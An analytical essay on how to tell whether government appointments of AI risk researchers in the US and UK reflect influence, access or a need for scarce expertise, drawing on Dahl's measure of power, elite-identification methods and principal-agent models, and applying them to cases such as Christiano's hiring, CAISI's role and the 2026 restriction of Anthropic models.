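# Telling influence, access and expertise supply apart in government appointments of AI risk researchers

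## What a government appointment can and cannot show

Since 2023 the British and American governments have hired researchers who study severe risks from artificial intelligence (AI), such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or acting outside its developers' control. Many joined the public bodies that test advanced AI models, and others became advisers. A given hire may show that advocates of AI safety hold political power, as commentators often conclude, but a government may also appoint someone to hear their views or because it needs a skill that few people have.

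One American appointment fits all three accounts. In April 2024 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Paul Christiano Head of AI Safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (Axios, 2024) reported the hire on 16 April. According to the U.S. Commerce Department's press release, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he would design and run tests of frontier models (the most capable of the day) for abilities that matter to national security, and contribute guidance on such tests and on ways to reduce risk. He had led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements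 of its answers. He had also founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on keeping future systems in line with human interests, and had started a project for testing developers' models from outside, which now belongs to the organisation METR.

Christiano's work on the guidance for reducing risk could be evidence of influence, because a researcher from the non-profit world was helping to shape what the American government recommended to AI companies. It may also show only access, since he could contribute advice without deciding what was adopted. He worked under a director, Elizabeth Kelly, who answered to the department. The appointment could also reflect a need for expertise, because the tests required someone who had built such tests before, and in 2024 there were probably few candidates. Raimondo's description of the new team as "the best in their fields"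 doesn't help decide between these explanations, because a cabinet secretary would say that under any of them.

Two testing bodies come up repeatedly in cases like this one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a British government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, succeeded the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. It evaluates models and makes voluntary agreements with their developers. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses the unit's current name, which dates from autumn 2026. An executive order that September had told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*.

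### Why someone was hired, and what followed

Influence means that the appointment changes what a government decides or does. Access means that decision-makers regularly hear the appointee, who has no power over the decision. Expertise supply means that the government hired the appointee for a scarce skill it needed, whatever their views or connections.

Expertise supply is a claim about why a government appoints someone, while influence and access are claims about the appointment's effects, so all three can be true of the same appointment. Evidence of Christiano's technical skill therefore doesn't count against his having had influence, although people argue as if it did. A government can hire an engineer purely for her skill and then change what it does because of her test results.

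Skill is only one reason governments appoint people. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, joined the US AI Safety Institute in the same round as Christiano. The U.S. Commerce Department assigned him to lead the institute's dealings with civil society groups so that its work would reflect a range of views, a motive closer to representation. Governments also want loyalty, and doubts about it can end an appointment. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Collin Burns lost the directorship of CAISI after the White House realised he had worked for the AI developer Anthropic. Whatever the motive for the appointment, the appointee may be ignored, be heard, or change a decision.

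To call a decision changed, one has to know what it would have been otherwise. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, a paper of 1957, built his definition on that comparison. A has power over B in so far as A can bring B to act in a way that B otherwise would not. He measured the amount as a difference between two probabilities:

M = P(B does x, given that A acts) − P(B does x, given that A does not act)

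If the Senate would vote for a tax rise with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the President, and with probability 0.1 without one, then M, Dahl's measure of the President's power over the Senate, is the difference, 0.3. If the two probabilities are equal, M is zero and the President has no power over the Senate, however often it votes as he wishes. M is negative when a request makes the requested action less likely. Dahl's example is a father who asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, which prompts the son to go swimming instead.

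The effect of an appointment can be measured against leaving the post empty or against giving it to the runner-up. In an invented example, a department would publish a testing standard with probability 0.7 if a certain researcher holds the post, 0.6 if the runner-up holds it, and 0.2 if it stays empty. Appointing the researcher raises the probability by 0.5 compared with an empty post, but by only 0.1 compared with the runner-up. Claims about the power of AI safety advocates are usually about the difference from the runner-up, but the evidence offered for them usually shows the difference from an empty post. The gap between the two depends on who else could have done the job and might have taken it. If there was almost no one else, the runner-up's figure drops towards that of the empty post, and a person hired only for a scarce skill may make a large difference to what the government does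 because the skill is scarce.

Dahl added two conditions that are easy to check but often skipped: A's action must come before B's, and there must be some connection between them. He imagined a company president whose new policies are always obeyed instantly. An investigator then finds that the head of sales had proposed each one to him beforehand. A minister's speech that resembles an adviser's paper is therefore weak evidence of influence unless the paper came first and reached the minister.

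Records of success can mislead even when the timing is right. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by how far the Senate's decisions between 1946 and 1954 varied with their votes. Dahl then pointed out that a senator who took no position, guessed how the majority would vote and voted the same way would rank at the top despite having no influence. He called this senator a chameleon, and he called a senator who followed one powerful colleague a satellite. An adviser who recommends only what the minister already means to do is also a chameleon, and would look very influential in a tally of accepted recommendations.

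The same rankings show that influence in one policy area may not extend to another. Senators Hill and Green ranked high on foreign policy and near the bottom on tax, while Senator Millikin ranked second on tax and well down the list on foreign policy. Similarly, an AI researcher who shapes how a government tests models may have no effect on its export controls or on whether it regulates developers.

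### The appointee and the network

Many of these researchers have links to the funders, institutes, fellowships, laboratories and personal circles concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, here called the risk network. People disagree about where that network ends. Even if they agreed, an appointee's influence would count as the network's only if policy had also moved towards what its members wanted.

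Suppose Christiano persuaded NIST to adopt a better statistical method for scoring models. He would have had influence, but it would count as a victory for the network only if the network had been pressing for something similar. Now suppose he argued for a stricter rule and officials, out of irritation, adopted a weaker one than they had planned. He would have had negative influence in Dahl's sense, and the result would have been a setback for the network.

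A network can also get what it wants through an outsider. Henry de Zoete advised the British Prime Minister on AI until July 2024. The Oxford Martin School's profile, *Henry de Zoete*, credits him with leading the UK's approach to AI, including the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety and the creation of AISI. It lists earlier work as an education adviser, the founding of a technology company and several board seats, but no job in AI risk research. If the network wanted a government institute for testing frontier models, then on this account an outsider delivered it. The profile comes from the institution where he now works, so the claim that he led this work comes from a friendly source. A count limited to appointees with a background in risk research would have missed him.

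The direction of policy is hard to judge too. NIST has CAISI evaluate models for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which most people worried about catastrophe would welcome. It also has CAISI guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which many of the same people would not. Whether the network appears to have got what it wanted therefore depends on which task an analyst looks at. A more reliable method is to list what the network was asking for before the appointment and compare the outcome with each item.

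The appointment is itself a government decision, and the network may have brought it about, for example by recommending the candidate to a minister who would otherwise have picked someone else. That would be influence over the hire, but it would not show whether the person then changed anything.

### Position, reputation and decision

Political scientists and sociologists debated a similar inference in the 1950s and 1960s. Domhoff's *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy* summarizes the three resulting methods as the questions of who sits, who stands out, and who wins.

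In *The Power Elite* (1956), C. Wright Mills argued that a small group at the top of the corporations, the executive branch and the military made the decisions of national consequence in the United States. He supported this with the social and economic connections of the people in those positions. Floyd Hunter's earlier study, *Community Power Structure* (1953), relied on reputation. He asked informants in Atlanta to name the city's most powerful people, and he concluded that a few business leaders held power there.

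Dahl objected to both. In 1958 he called it "a remarkable and indeed astounding fact" (quoted by Domhoff) that neither man had seriously tried to test his hypothesis on specific cases. His own study of New Haven, *Who Governs?* (1961), followed decisions on party nominations, urban redevelopment and public education, and recorded who had successfully proposed or vetoed something. According to Hoffmann-Lange's *Methods of Elite Identification* (2018), Dahl found 50 top leaders, of whom 27 had influenced a single decision and only three had succeeded in more than one field of policy. Only 11 of the 50 were social or economic notables, so a list of the city's most prominent residents would have been a poor guide to who influenced decisions.

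Domhoff reports that later studies of Atlanta, some of them using Dahl's own method, supported Hunter's findings, and that in Dallas all three methods led to the same conclusion. Domhoff sides with Hunter and Mills and has published a long critique of Dahl's New Haven study, so he is not a neutral judge, but agreement between methods is good evidence about the cities where it occurred. It suggests that position can be a fair proxy for power in a town with a small and settled elite. National policy on a new technology looks much less like such a town, because it involves several departments, a few large companies and frequent reorganisations.

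Counting appointments is the positional method of identifying who holds power. A list of safety researchers in government shows who holds posts, but it doesn't establish that they influence decisions. Hoffmann-Lange describes general problems with the method that apply here with little adjustment. Position-holders are not equally powerful, so a plain count gives a part-time adviser the same weight as the head of a unit. People may also not use the power that comes with their position. The method tends to miss people whose influence rests on good information, close connections or skill in bargaining, and who may have no post at all. It also has no rule for deciding who belongs to the group, which matters a good deal when the group is as loosely bounded as the risk network. *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of Dahl's book, describes confusing potential with actual power as perhaps the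 most common basic error in the field, made by scholars and conspiracy theorists alike.

According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a White House official told The Information that the leadership of CAISI, the government's main centre for testing AI models, needed to move closer to where the administration made its decisions on AI. If that is accurate, CAISI's leaders held their positions while at some distance from those decisions.

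A careful count could still show that a government recruits heavily from a handful of institutes. Hoffmann-Lange considers the positional method sound for studying the backgrounds and careers of people in high posts, and reliable as long as the researcher documents the selection rules. To judge whether a group is over-represented, it is better to compare its share of posts with its share of the candidate pool. Students of elites usually use its share of the population instead, but by that standard almost any specialism is over-represented in the office that needs it. If half the people able to run a test for dangerous capabilities come from the risk network, one would expect hiring on skill alone to give the network half the posts.

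The other two methods also have weaknesses. Press articles that name the most powerful people in AI policy are an informal version of Hunter's method, and Hoffmann-Lange warns that a small number of informants may reproduce "images of power" rather than actual power. Studying decisions comes closest to measuring influence as defined above, but the researcher has to choose which decisions to study, and a few issues cannot represent all national policy. The researcher can also credit the wrong person, because someone who visibly wins an argument may be acting for a superior or an outside patron. When Edward Laumann and David Knoke applied the method to American energy and health policy in the 1980s, they found that the main actors were organisations, not individuals. They studied only two fields, but their finding is a reason to be careful about crediting a change in AI policy to one appointee.

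In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) thought that both camps had chosen methods that fixed their conclusions in advance. They argued that people exercise power when they win a decision, but also when they keep a matter from coming up for decision at all. A study of actual decisions cannot detect this second kind of power. An appointee might quietly talk a minister out of a bill before anyone drafts it, and the success would not appear in any list of outputs. A government might also appoint a well-known critic to a committee whose terms of reference leave out everything the critic cares about.

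It is hard to find evidence for something that did not happen. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), a reply in the *American Political Science Review*, objected that Bachrach and Baratz's second face of power confused covert control by particular people with the general bias of a political system, and that their approach did not help empirical research. Dahl had raised a related worry in 1958. If the visible leaders turn out not to rule, someone who believes in a ruling elite can always suppose that hidden leaders stand behind them, and others behind those. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to every case. A draft bill that disappears, or a consultation that a department announces and never opens, leaves documents behind, so someone can ask who stopped it. Claims of influence are weak when they rest only on silence about a topic that nobody dared to raise, because that silence leaves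 no record.

### The kinds of post

A title shows little about the terms of a person's employment, which affect how to interpret later facts about that person. In the United States, a political appointee is chosen by the President or someone acting for the President, and normally leaves with the administration. A career employee is hired through open competition and normally stays when the administration changes. Agencies can also hire outside the standard competition, into the excepted service, which they use for specialists and fixed-term experts and which also includes some political staff. A special government employee is a temporary official, paid or unpaid, whom the agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year and who may keep an outside job. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university, a state or local government or an eligible non-profit can lend an employee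 to a federal agency, usually for up to two years with a possible extension, after which the employee returns.

In Britain, a civil servant gets the job on merit, usually after open competition, and serves whichever party governs. A special adviser is a temporary civil servant whom a minister picks personally, who may give party-political advice, and whose job ends when the minister's does. Ministers choose direct ministerial appointees without the regulated competition for public appointments, typically for short advisory roles or to lead reviews, and often without pay. One career can include several such roles. According to the Oxford Martin School, de Zoete was a special adviser in the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013, was a non-executive member of the Cabinet Office board from 2020 to 2024, and also advised the Prime Minister on AI.

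How long an appointee usually stays depends on their type of contract, so leaving or staying is not in itself a sign of how much influence they had. Nearly all special advisers leave after an election, so leaving then does not necessarily mean that an adviser lost an argument, and a career official may stay without having won one.

### What each reading predicts

A marker is an observable fact about a post or its holder that is more likely under one reading of the appointment than under another. Four kinds are useful. Decision rights are recognised powers to propose, approve, carry out or monitor a decision. Budget control is the power to commit public money or to hire, which someone working in a well-funded unit may lack. Survival means that a person, post, unit or programme continues after the government or its leader changes. Traceable outputs are texts, tests, rules or spending decisions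 for which someone can document a path from the appointee to policy.

No single marker is enough to classify an appointment. Each row of the table describes what to expect if only that reading were true, but a real appointment can match more than one row, since a skilled hire may also have influence.

| Reading | Decision rights | Budget control | Survival | Traceable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
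| Influence | The holder can propose, approve or block policy, and other officials act on it | Likely, though a trusted adviser may do without it | The changed policy lasts, or a successor has to make an effort to undo it; the person may go | A rule, test or spending decision that departs from the earlier plan, with drafts that lead back to the holder |
| Access | A seat at meetings or a right to comment, with no vote and no veto | None beyond the holder's own office | The seat depends on the minister or official who granted it and tends to go when they do | Memos, minutes and reports, with no documented effect on the decision |
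| Expertise supply | Control over technical method, while others decide what to do with the results | Possibly a large team and budget, for purposes that others have set | The function continues as long as the state needs the skill, and a successor with the same skill but different views can take over | Tests and technical guidance that a comparable specialist would have produced in much the same form |

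## What the appointee may decide and spend

Someone with a title such as Head of AI Safety could set a government's policy on AI models, or run tests for the people who set it. Job descriptions, written delegations and organisation charts can usually show which. The method is to take one decision at a time and ask which parts of it the appointee can carry out.

### The four steps of a decision

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a decision into four steps. Initiation means drawing up proposals for the use of resources, and ratification means choosing which proposals go ahead. Implementation means carrying out the chosen proposals. Monitoring means measuring how well the people responsible performed and rewarding them accordingly. Fama and Jensen grouped initiation and implementation as decision management, because the same people usually do both, and called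 ratification and monitoring decision control.

"Separation of Ownership and Control" (Fama and Jensen, 1983) tries to explain why large companies survive although the managers who make the decisions bear little of the loss when one goes wrong. Its answer is that such organisations keep management and control in different hands. One person may manage some decisions and control others, but nobody has exclusive rights to do both for the same decision. Specialists get to initiate decisions because it is easier to have them draw up a plan, and someone else approve and check it, than to teach a superior all their detailed knowledge.

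Fama and Jensen analysed only private organisations, which, unlike ministries, go out of business if they cost too much to run. But officials, like the managers of those organisations, spend money that isn't theirs, and the point about knowledge being hard to transfer applies to AI testing at least as well as to manufacturing. If it holds, a government that hires an AI researcher will tend to let her design and run tests while someone else keeps the power to approve them, whether it wanted her skill or wanted to please her allies. Rights to initiate and implement are therefore weak evidence for any one reading of the appointment. A right to ratify is better evidence of influence, because the government could have had her skill without granting that right.

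To code a post, an analyst picks a decision, such as which models a testing body will evaluate, and records whether the appointee can take each step alone, shares it with others or has no part in it.

| Step | Verbs in the job description | What a written delegation would grant | What the organisation chart would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Design, develop, propose | The right to put options to the person who decides | A direct line to that person |
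| Ratification | Approve, determine, authorise | Power to decide in the minister's or agency head's name, with limits | Other units' proposals passing through the post |
| Implementation | Run, deliver, manage | Power to hire, contract or direct staff | A team under the post |
| Monitoring | Review, audit, hold to account | The right to demand reports or stop work | Units that answer to the post without belonging to it |

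Where the documents disagree, a signed delegation of authority should count for more than a job description, which someone may have written to attract applicants. The words "lead" and "coordinate" don't establish what the appointee may decide or spend, if anything.

How Paul Christiano's post at the US AI Safety Institute is coded depends on which decision is being studied. His work on tests gave him a part in initiating and implementing the institute's testing programme. If the decision is whether a company may release a model, the post scores nothing on ratification, because the institute worked through voluntary agreements. Fama and Jensen use "monitoring" to mean checking the people who carry out a decision, so testing a company's model counts as monitoring only if the government has already decided what the company must do.

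A person's rights may also come from another job. In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which says the force will "coordinate" the federal government's efforts and its dealings with companies, consumers and other groups. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) called it unclear what the appointment meant for the industry, since federal regulation of AI is limited. The new title appears to carry none of the four steps. But Clayton leads the force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that oversees federal hiring.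 The trade commission can take companies to court. A coder who looked only at the force would miss that power, but it belongs to the commission and should not be credited to the force.

Britain's AI Taskforce, which the government set up in July 2026, formally has several leaders. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) names Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, as the chair, reporting directly to the Prime Minister. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, "will lead the Taskforce" and attends Cabinet. The taskforce reports to him and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo. In August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) named Ollie Ilott, a senior civil servant, as another leader. Given these reporting lines, Narayan is the most likely to approve policy and Ilott the most likely to manage staff and delivery.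 Vallance has the most direct access to the Prime Minister, but the announcement doesn't give him any decisions to take alone.

### How an expert without formal power can steer

An adviser who cannot approve anything may still get the decision they want. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its mathematical model, different people can hold the two kinds of authority because one knows more than the other.

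In the model, a superior employs a subordinate to investigate several projects that look identical at first. At least one would be seriously harmful, so nobody wants to choose without knowing more. The superior has probability E of learning what every project would bring, and the subordinate has probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, but the burden grows as they do.

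If the superior is informed, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite. It is worth b to him and, on average, αB to her, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well his favourite serves her aims. A second number, β, measures how well her favourite serves his. She could refuse the proposal, but then she would get nothing, and αB is more than nothing. She could choose a different project, but she might hit the harmful one. So she approves what he suggests. With the costs of effort written as g, their expected payoffs are:

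u(superior) = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

u(subordinate) = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

The two cost functions can differ. The subordinate's choice prevails whenever he is informed and his superior isn't, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. In those cases he has real authority, although she keeps the right to overrule him.

Suppose, for illustration, that a minister has time to master one technical question in five (E = 0.2) and her adviser on AI masters nine in ten (e = 0.9). The adviser's proposal decides the matter with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the minister's own view decides it with probability 0.2. In the remaining 0.08, nothing happens because neither of them knows enough. If the minister mastered seven questions in ten, the probability that the adviser's proposal decides the matter would fall to 0.27.

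The adviser's real authority over 72 per cent of decisions gives him influence over that many only when compared with an empty post, because those projects would not have gone ahead without him. Compared with a runner-up, he may influence far fewer. Aghion and Tirole describe a special case with two worthwhile projects, in which α is the probability that the adviser and the minister prefer the same one. If α is 0.6, the adviser's choice differs from what an informed minister would have wanted in 0.72 × 0.4, or about 29 per cent, of decisions. These are the decisions he changes compared with an equally knowledgeable runner-up who shares the minister's preferences. If α is 1, he changes none compared with that runner-up, however many of his proposals the minister accepts.

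Some of the conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority in the model are common in AI policy. An overloaded superior learns less about each proposal, and an urgent decision leaves her little time to investigate. Several superiors may also supervise less than one would, because each gains only part of the benefit of stepping in. A superior may also hold back on purpose, because in the model a subordinate works less hard when he expects to be overruled. A minister who often overrules her expert will therefore get fewer good proposals from him.

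Aghion and Tirole also ask when a superior would hand over the formal right to decide. When she wants to make the job attractive to the subordinate, she gives away decisions that matter little to her, or on which she trusts him, and keeps those she cares about. This makes formal rights an awkward marker of influence. A government may let a researcher decide how to score a model because no minister minds how the scoring works. A researcher could therefore have many delegated powers but no say over anything the government thinks important.

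The model also shows why an expert who gives few briefings may still have real authority. A subordinate may have early information that would make it easier for the superior to investigate for herself. He gains by sharing it only if β is greater than e, meaning that her favourite project would serve him well enough to make up for losing control. An expert who knows a lot and disagrees with the minister therefore does better by withholding such information from her.

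Aghion and Tirole illustrated the theory with companies and did not test it on ministers. They also noted that the superior's automatic approval depends on how they set up the payoffs. If the subordinate can prove what he knows, the superior may be able to insist on evidence that a proposal isn't harmful before she agrees to it. A larger difficulty in applying the model to AI policy is that it has only one source of advice, while a real minister also hears from officials, companies and rival departments, who can each tell her what the adviser left out.

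David Sacks, a technology investor who became Trump's first AI czar, seems to have had real authority without formal power. KUNR describes his role as advising the administration, while Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* calls him and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, "key architects" of its AI agenda. Superior technical knowledge probably doesn't explain his influence, since Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) notes that both men were experts in technology investment, not in evaluating AI models. Trust and shared aims, represented by a high α in the model, may explain it better. Shared aims would also make it harder to tell how much Sacks changed, because a president who already agreed with him might have done much the same on another investor's advice.

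### Two legal tests of power

Courts and legislators also need to know which posts carry power. In the United States, this question arises under the Appointments Clause of the Constitution, which controls how "Officers of the United States" get their posts. The President must nominate the most senior officers, and the Senate must consent. The clause does not cover ordinary employees.

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court considered the powers of the Federal Election Commission. Under a system Congress had set up, its own leaders appointed most of the commission's voting members. The commission could bring civil lawsuits, make rules, temporarily disqualify candidates who failed to file reports, and authorise spending on party conventions above the legal limit. The Court held that only properly appointed officers could exercise such powers. A law review note, *Congressional Power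 Under the Appointments Clause After Buckley v. Valeo* (1977), concluded that the Court was right to read the Constitution as barring Congress from directly appointing anyone with "significant authority".

Under the Supreme Court's *Lucia v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018), an officer holds a continuing position established by law and exercises "significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States". The commission's administrative law judges, who hear cases against people accused of breaking securities law, met both requirements. The Court based the first requirement on an 1879 case about doctors who did occasional medical examinations for the government, and who were employees rather than officers because their duties were temporary. It left "significant authority" loosely defined, and the Congressional Research Service noted that it declined to "refine or enhance"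 that part of the test.

A researcher who tests models under voluntary agreements makes no rules and brings no lawsuits, so they would probably count as an employee. A special government employee may also fail the requirement of a continuing position, because the job is temporary. For coding purposes, passing the test is good evidence of formal authority, but someone who fails it may still have a great deal of real authority.

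In Britain, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires a code of conduct that bars special advisers from authorising public spending, managing civil servants other than fellow special advisers, or exercising legal powers of their own. They can pass on a minister's instructions and ask officials for information. A special adviser on AI therefore scores zero on ratification by law. If officials treat the adviser's wishes as orders, they do so because they believe the minister supports those wishes.

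In 1997 Tony Blair's government made an exception by using an Order in Council, a formal legal instrument, to let up to three advisers in Downing Street give orders to civil servants. Jonathan Powell and Alastair Campbell held that power, and Gordon Brown revoked the order in 2007. Most advisers have no such document recording their real authority.

### Elon Musk's role in 2025

American courts have spent more than a year on a case in which an appointee's formal authority did not match the control he appeared to have. In early 2025 Elon Musk was a special government employee and the public face of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's project to cut federal spending. DOGE gained access to the payment and email systems of USAID, the foreign aid agency, froze many of its payments and told much of its staff they were going on leave. Current and former USAID workers sued, arguing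 that Musk was acting as an officer without Senate confirmation.

Pierson (2025) reports in *US judge finds Musk's USAID cuts likely unconstitutional* that Musk and DOGE argued he was strictly an adviser and that agency officials were responsible for the cuts. In a preliminary ruling in March 2025, Judge Theodore Chuang in Maryland found instead that Musk and DOGE had effectively exercised direct control over the agency, and he ordered them to restore its workers' access to their computers. But he didn't block the mass termination of contracts and staff. He thought those steps were probably unconstitutional too, but government officials not named in the lawsuit had approved them.

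The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit suspended Chuang's order later that month because it thought Musk had probably acted as an adviser. The court considered much the same events as Chuang but reached the opposite view of who was in control.

The lawsuit continued, and in February 2026 the Maryland court refused to stop the plaintiffs' lawyers from questioning Musk under oath, according to *Judge Clears Way for Musk Deposition Over Dismantling of USAID* (2026) from Democracy Defenders Fund, which is on the plaintiffs' side. In a separate case in Washington on 23 March 2026, Judge Tanya Chutkan let a similar claim go forward. The Daily Beast's *Trump's Bid to Kill Embarrassing Musk Lawsuit Fails Miserably* quotes her as writing that the head of DOGE was "not merely an influential advisor". At this stage a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim,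 so this was not a finding about what happened. Business Standard's *Musk must face lawsuit over alleged unconstitutional role as Trump advisor* quotes her view that the complaint "amply alleges" such decisions. Chutkan also dismissed broader claims against DOGE. As of late March 2026 both cases were still open, and neither court had finally decided whether Musk's role was lawful.

The government pointed to the officials responsible on paper, while the plaintiffs in Washington pointed to public statements, including DOGE's own announcements that it had terminated contracts. Both kinds of evidence can mislead, because an official may sign as a formality after someone else has made the choice, and a person who boasts of a decision may be taking credit for someone else's. Better evidence would be a dated instruction that came before the signature, and some sign of what happened to officials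 who refused. The same evidence would help to check claims by an AI adviser, or the adviser's admirers, that the adviser was behind a minister's decision.

### Who can commit the money

Control of money has its own rules. The powers to commit funds, hire staff and award grants are worth coding separately, although people often conflate them.

In Britain, Parliament votes money to departments, and the Treasury lets each department spend up to set limits without asking. Larger, novel or contentious spending needs Treasury consent. Inside the department, the accounting officer, normally its most senior civil servant, answers personally to Parliament for how the money is used and delegates parts of the budget to named officials. If a minister wants to spend in a way that the accounting officer considers improper or poor value, the minister has to give a written direction, which is unusually good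 evidence of who decided.

In the United States, Congress appropriates the money, the White House budget office releases it in portions, and federal law forbids officials to commit more than Congress has provided. Only a contracting officer with written authority can normally sign a contract for an agency. A scientist who heads a programme may choose the supplier in practice, but her promise doesn't bind the government unless someone with that authority signs. Hiring has its own personnel rules and requires approved positions, so a unit can have money for researchers but be unable to appoint them.

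Experts have the most discretion over grants. An accounting officer cannot easily tell a promising proposal on AI alignment from a poor one and will probably fund whatever the reviewers rank highest. This is a pure case of the Aghion and Tirole model, since the reviewers have the information and someone else approves the payments. Finding out who controls a grant programme therefore requires asking who wrote the call for proposals and who chose the reviewers, as well as who approved the payments.

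In April 2023 the British government announced a starting sum of £100 million, rather than an annual budget, for the taskforce that later became AISI. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce, but under the ordinary rules the science department's accounting officer answered for the money. Henry de Zoete also had a part in creating AISI, but as an adviser he could only propose it. A minister had to agree and an official had to release the funds.

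The Associated Press puts CAISI's annual allocation at $10 million, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. That implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI, or £60 million at $1.33 to the pound. AISI's grant programmes have been smaller. In May 2024 it announced £8.5 million for research on systemic AI safety, meaning risks to the institutions and infrastructure that use AI. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control, with outside backers that included Anthropic. The £500 million in the UK Budget of November 2026 covers far more than AISI, so citing it as the institute's budget, or as money that safety researchers control, overstates the amount several times over.

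People who did not come from AI risk research hold most of the formal control over these sums. In the United States, Congress sets the $10 million, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which Howard Lutnick runs. NDTV identified Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, as CAISI's interim head. In Britain, responsibility for AISI moved in July 2026 to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The Cabinet Office's announcement of the move sets out reporting lines but no budgets or spending limits. Vallance's title as chair of the AI Taskforce therefore isn't evidence that he controls AISI's money, and working at AISI does not give its technical leaders control of its whole budget. They may well hold delegated budgets or steer its grants, but the evidence for that would be a delegation letter or the record of a grant panel.

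A small budget limits an appointee's influence because a unit that can't pay for staff and computing can't run many tests. A large budget is weaker evidence of how much influence the appointee has, since a government that wanted researchers for their expertise would also spend heavily on testing, but would decide for itself what they tested. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press, so a budget increase could also reflect the wishes of a company that CAISI evaluates.

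### CAISI and the restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the American government restricted Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos. One might expect a national centre for testing AI to have a large say in such a decision.

The sequence is fairly well documented, though much of it comes from unnamed officials. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that the administration threatened Anthropic with export controls over access to Mythos for a foreign entity that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A couple of weeks later, on a Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with concerns that users could jailbreak the models (get around their safeguards). On Friday night the government sent a letter, signed by Lutnick, imposing export controls so strict that Anthropic took the models offline. According to NDTV, Lutnick lifted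 the restrictions nearly three weeks later, saying that the company had dealt with the government's safety concerns.

When each step of the decision is coded separately, the immediate push came from Amazon through Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, and Lutnick approved both the restrictions and their removal. CAISI appears in Axios's account only after the controls were in place, when its director, Chris Fall, was holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to the models abroad. Dahl's condition on timing rules out those meetings as a cause of the restrictions. The meetings could have affected the decision to lift the restrictions, since someone had to judge whether Anthropic's fixes were good enough and CAISI had the skills to do it. If Lutnick relied on CAISI's judgement, it had real authority over the reopening without any formal right to decide.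 A dated test result that reached him before he acted would support that.

Anthropic says that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, but Axios doesn't identify which office approved it. Whichever office it was, the episode resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which a subordinate may act without prior consent and the superior steps in afterwards if the stakes are high enough. Officials who clear a model under such an arrangement have real power over routine releases and much less over controversial ones. Bessent also learned of the problem from a company, which matters because the government's own testers have less real authority when a minister depends less on them for information.

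NDTV offers a further sign that CAISI was on the margins. When the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of cybersecurity weaknesses across federal agencies, it named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI. The omission is weaker evidence than it looks, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and could take part through it, and a list of departments need not mention every unit. But CAISI assesses cybersecurity risks from AI, so the White House would probably have named it if it considered CAISI a leading player.

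### Closer to the White House

Over the same year, it became less clear whom CAISI reported to. CNA, relaying The Information, reported in October 2026 that Lutnick had six months earlier invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CNA said the administration now planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to both men. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. These may be two accounts of the same change. An informal arrangement wouldn't alter the centre's legal position in the Commerce Department, and a coder who relied on the published organisation chart would miss the arrangement.

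Some people think that moving CAISI closer to the President could give it more prominence and perhaps more money, the Associated Press reports. The argument has some merit, because testers have a better chance of affecting a decision if their results reach the White House while officials are still weighing it than if they hear about it afterwards, as CAISI may have done in June. A White House official also told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department were a reason for the move. If so, a shorter chain of command might help.

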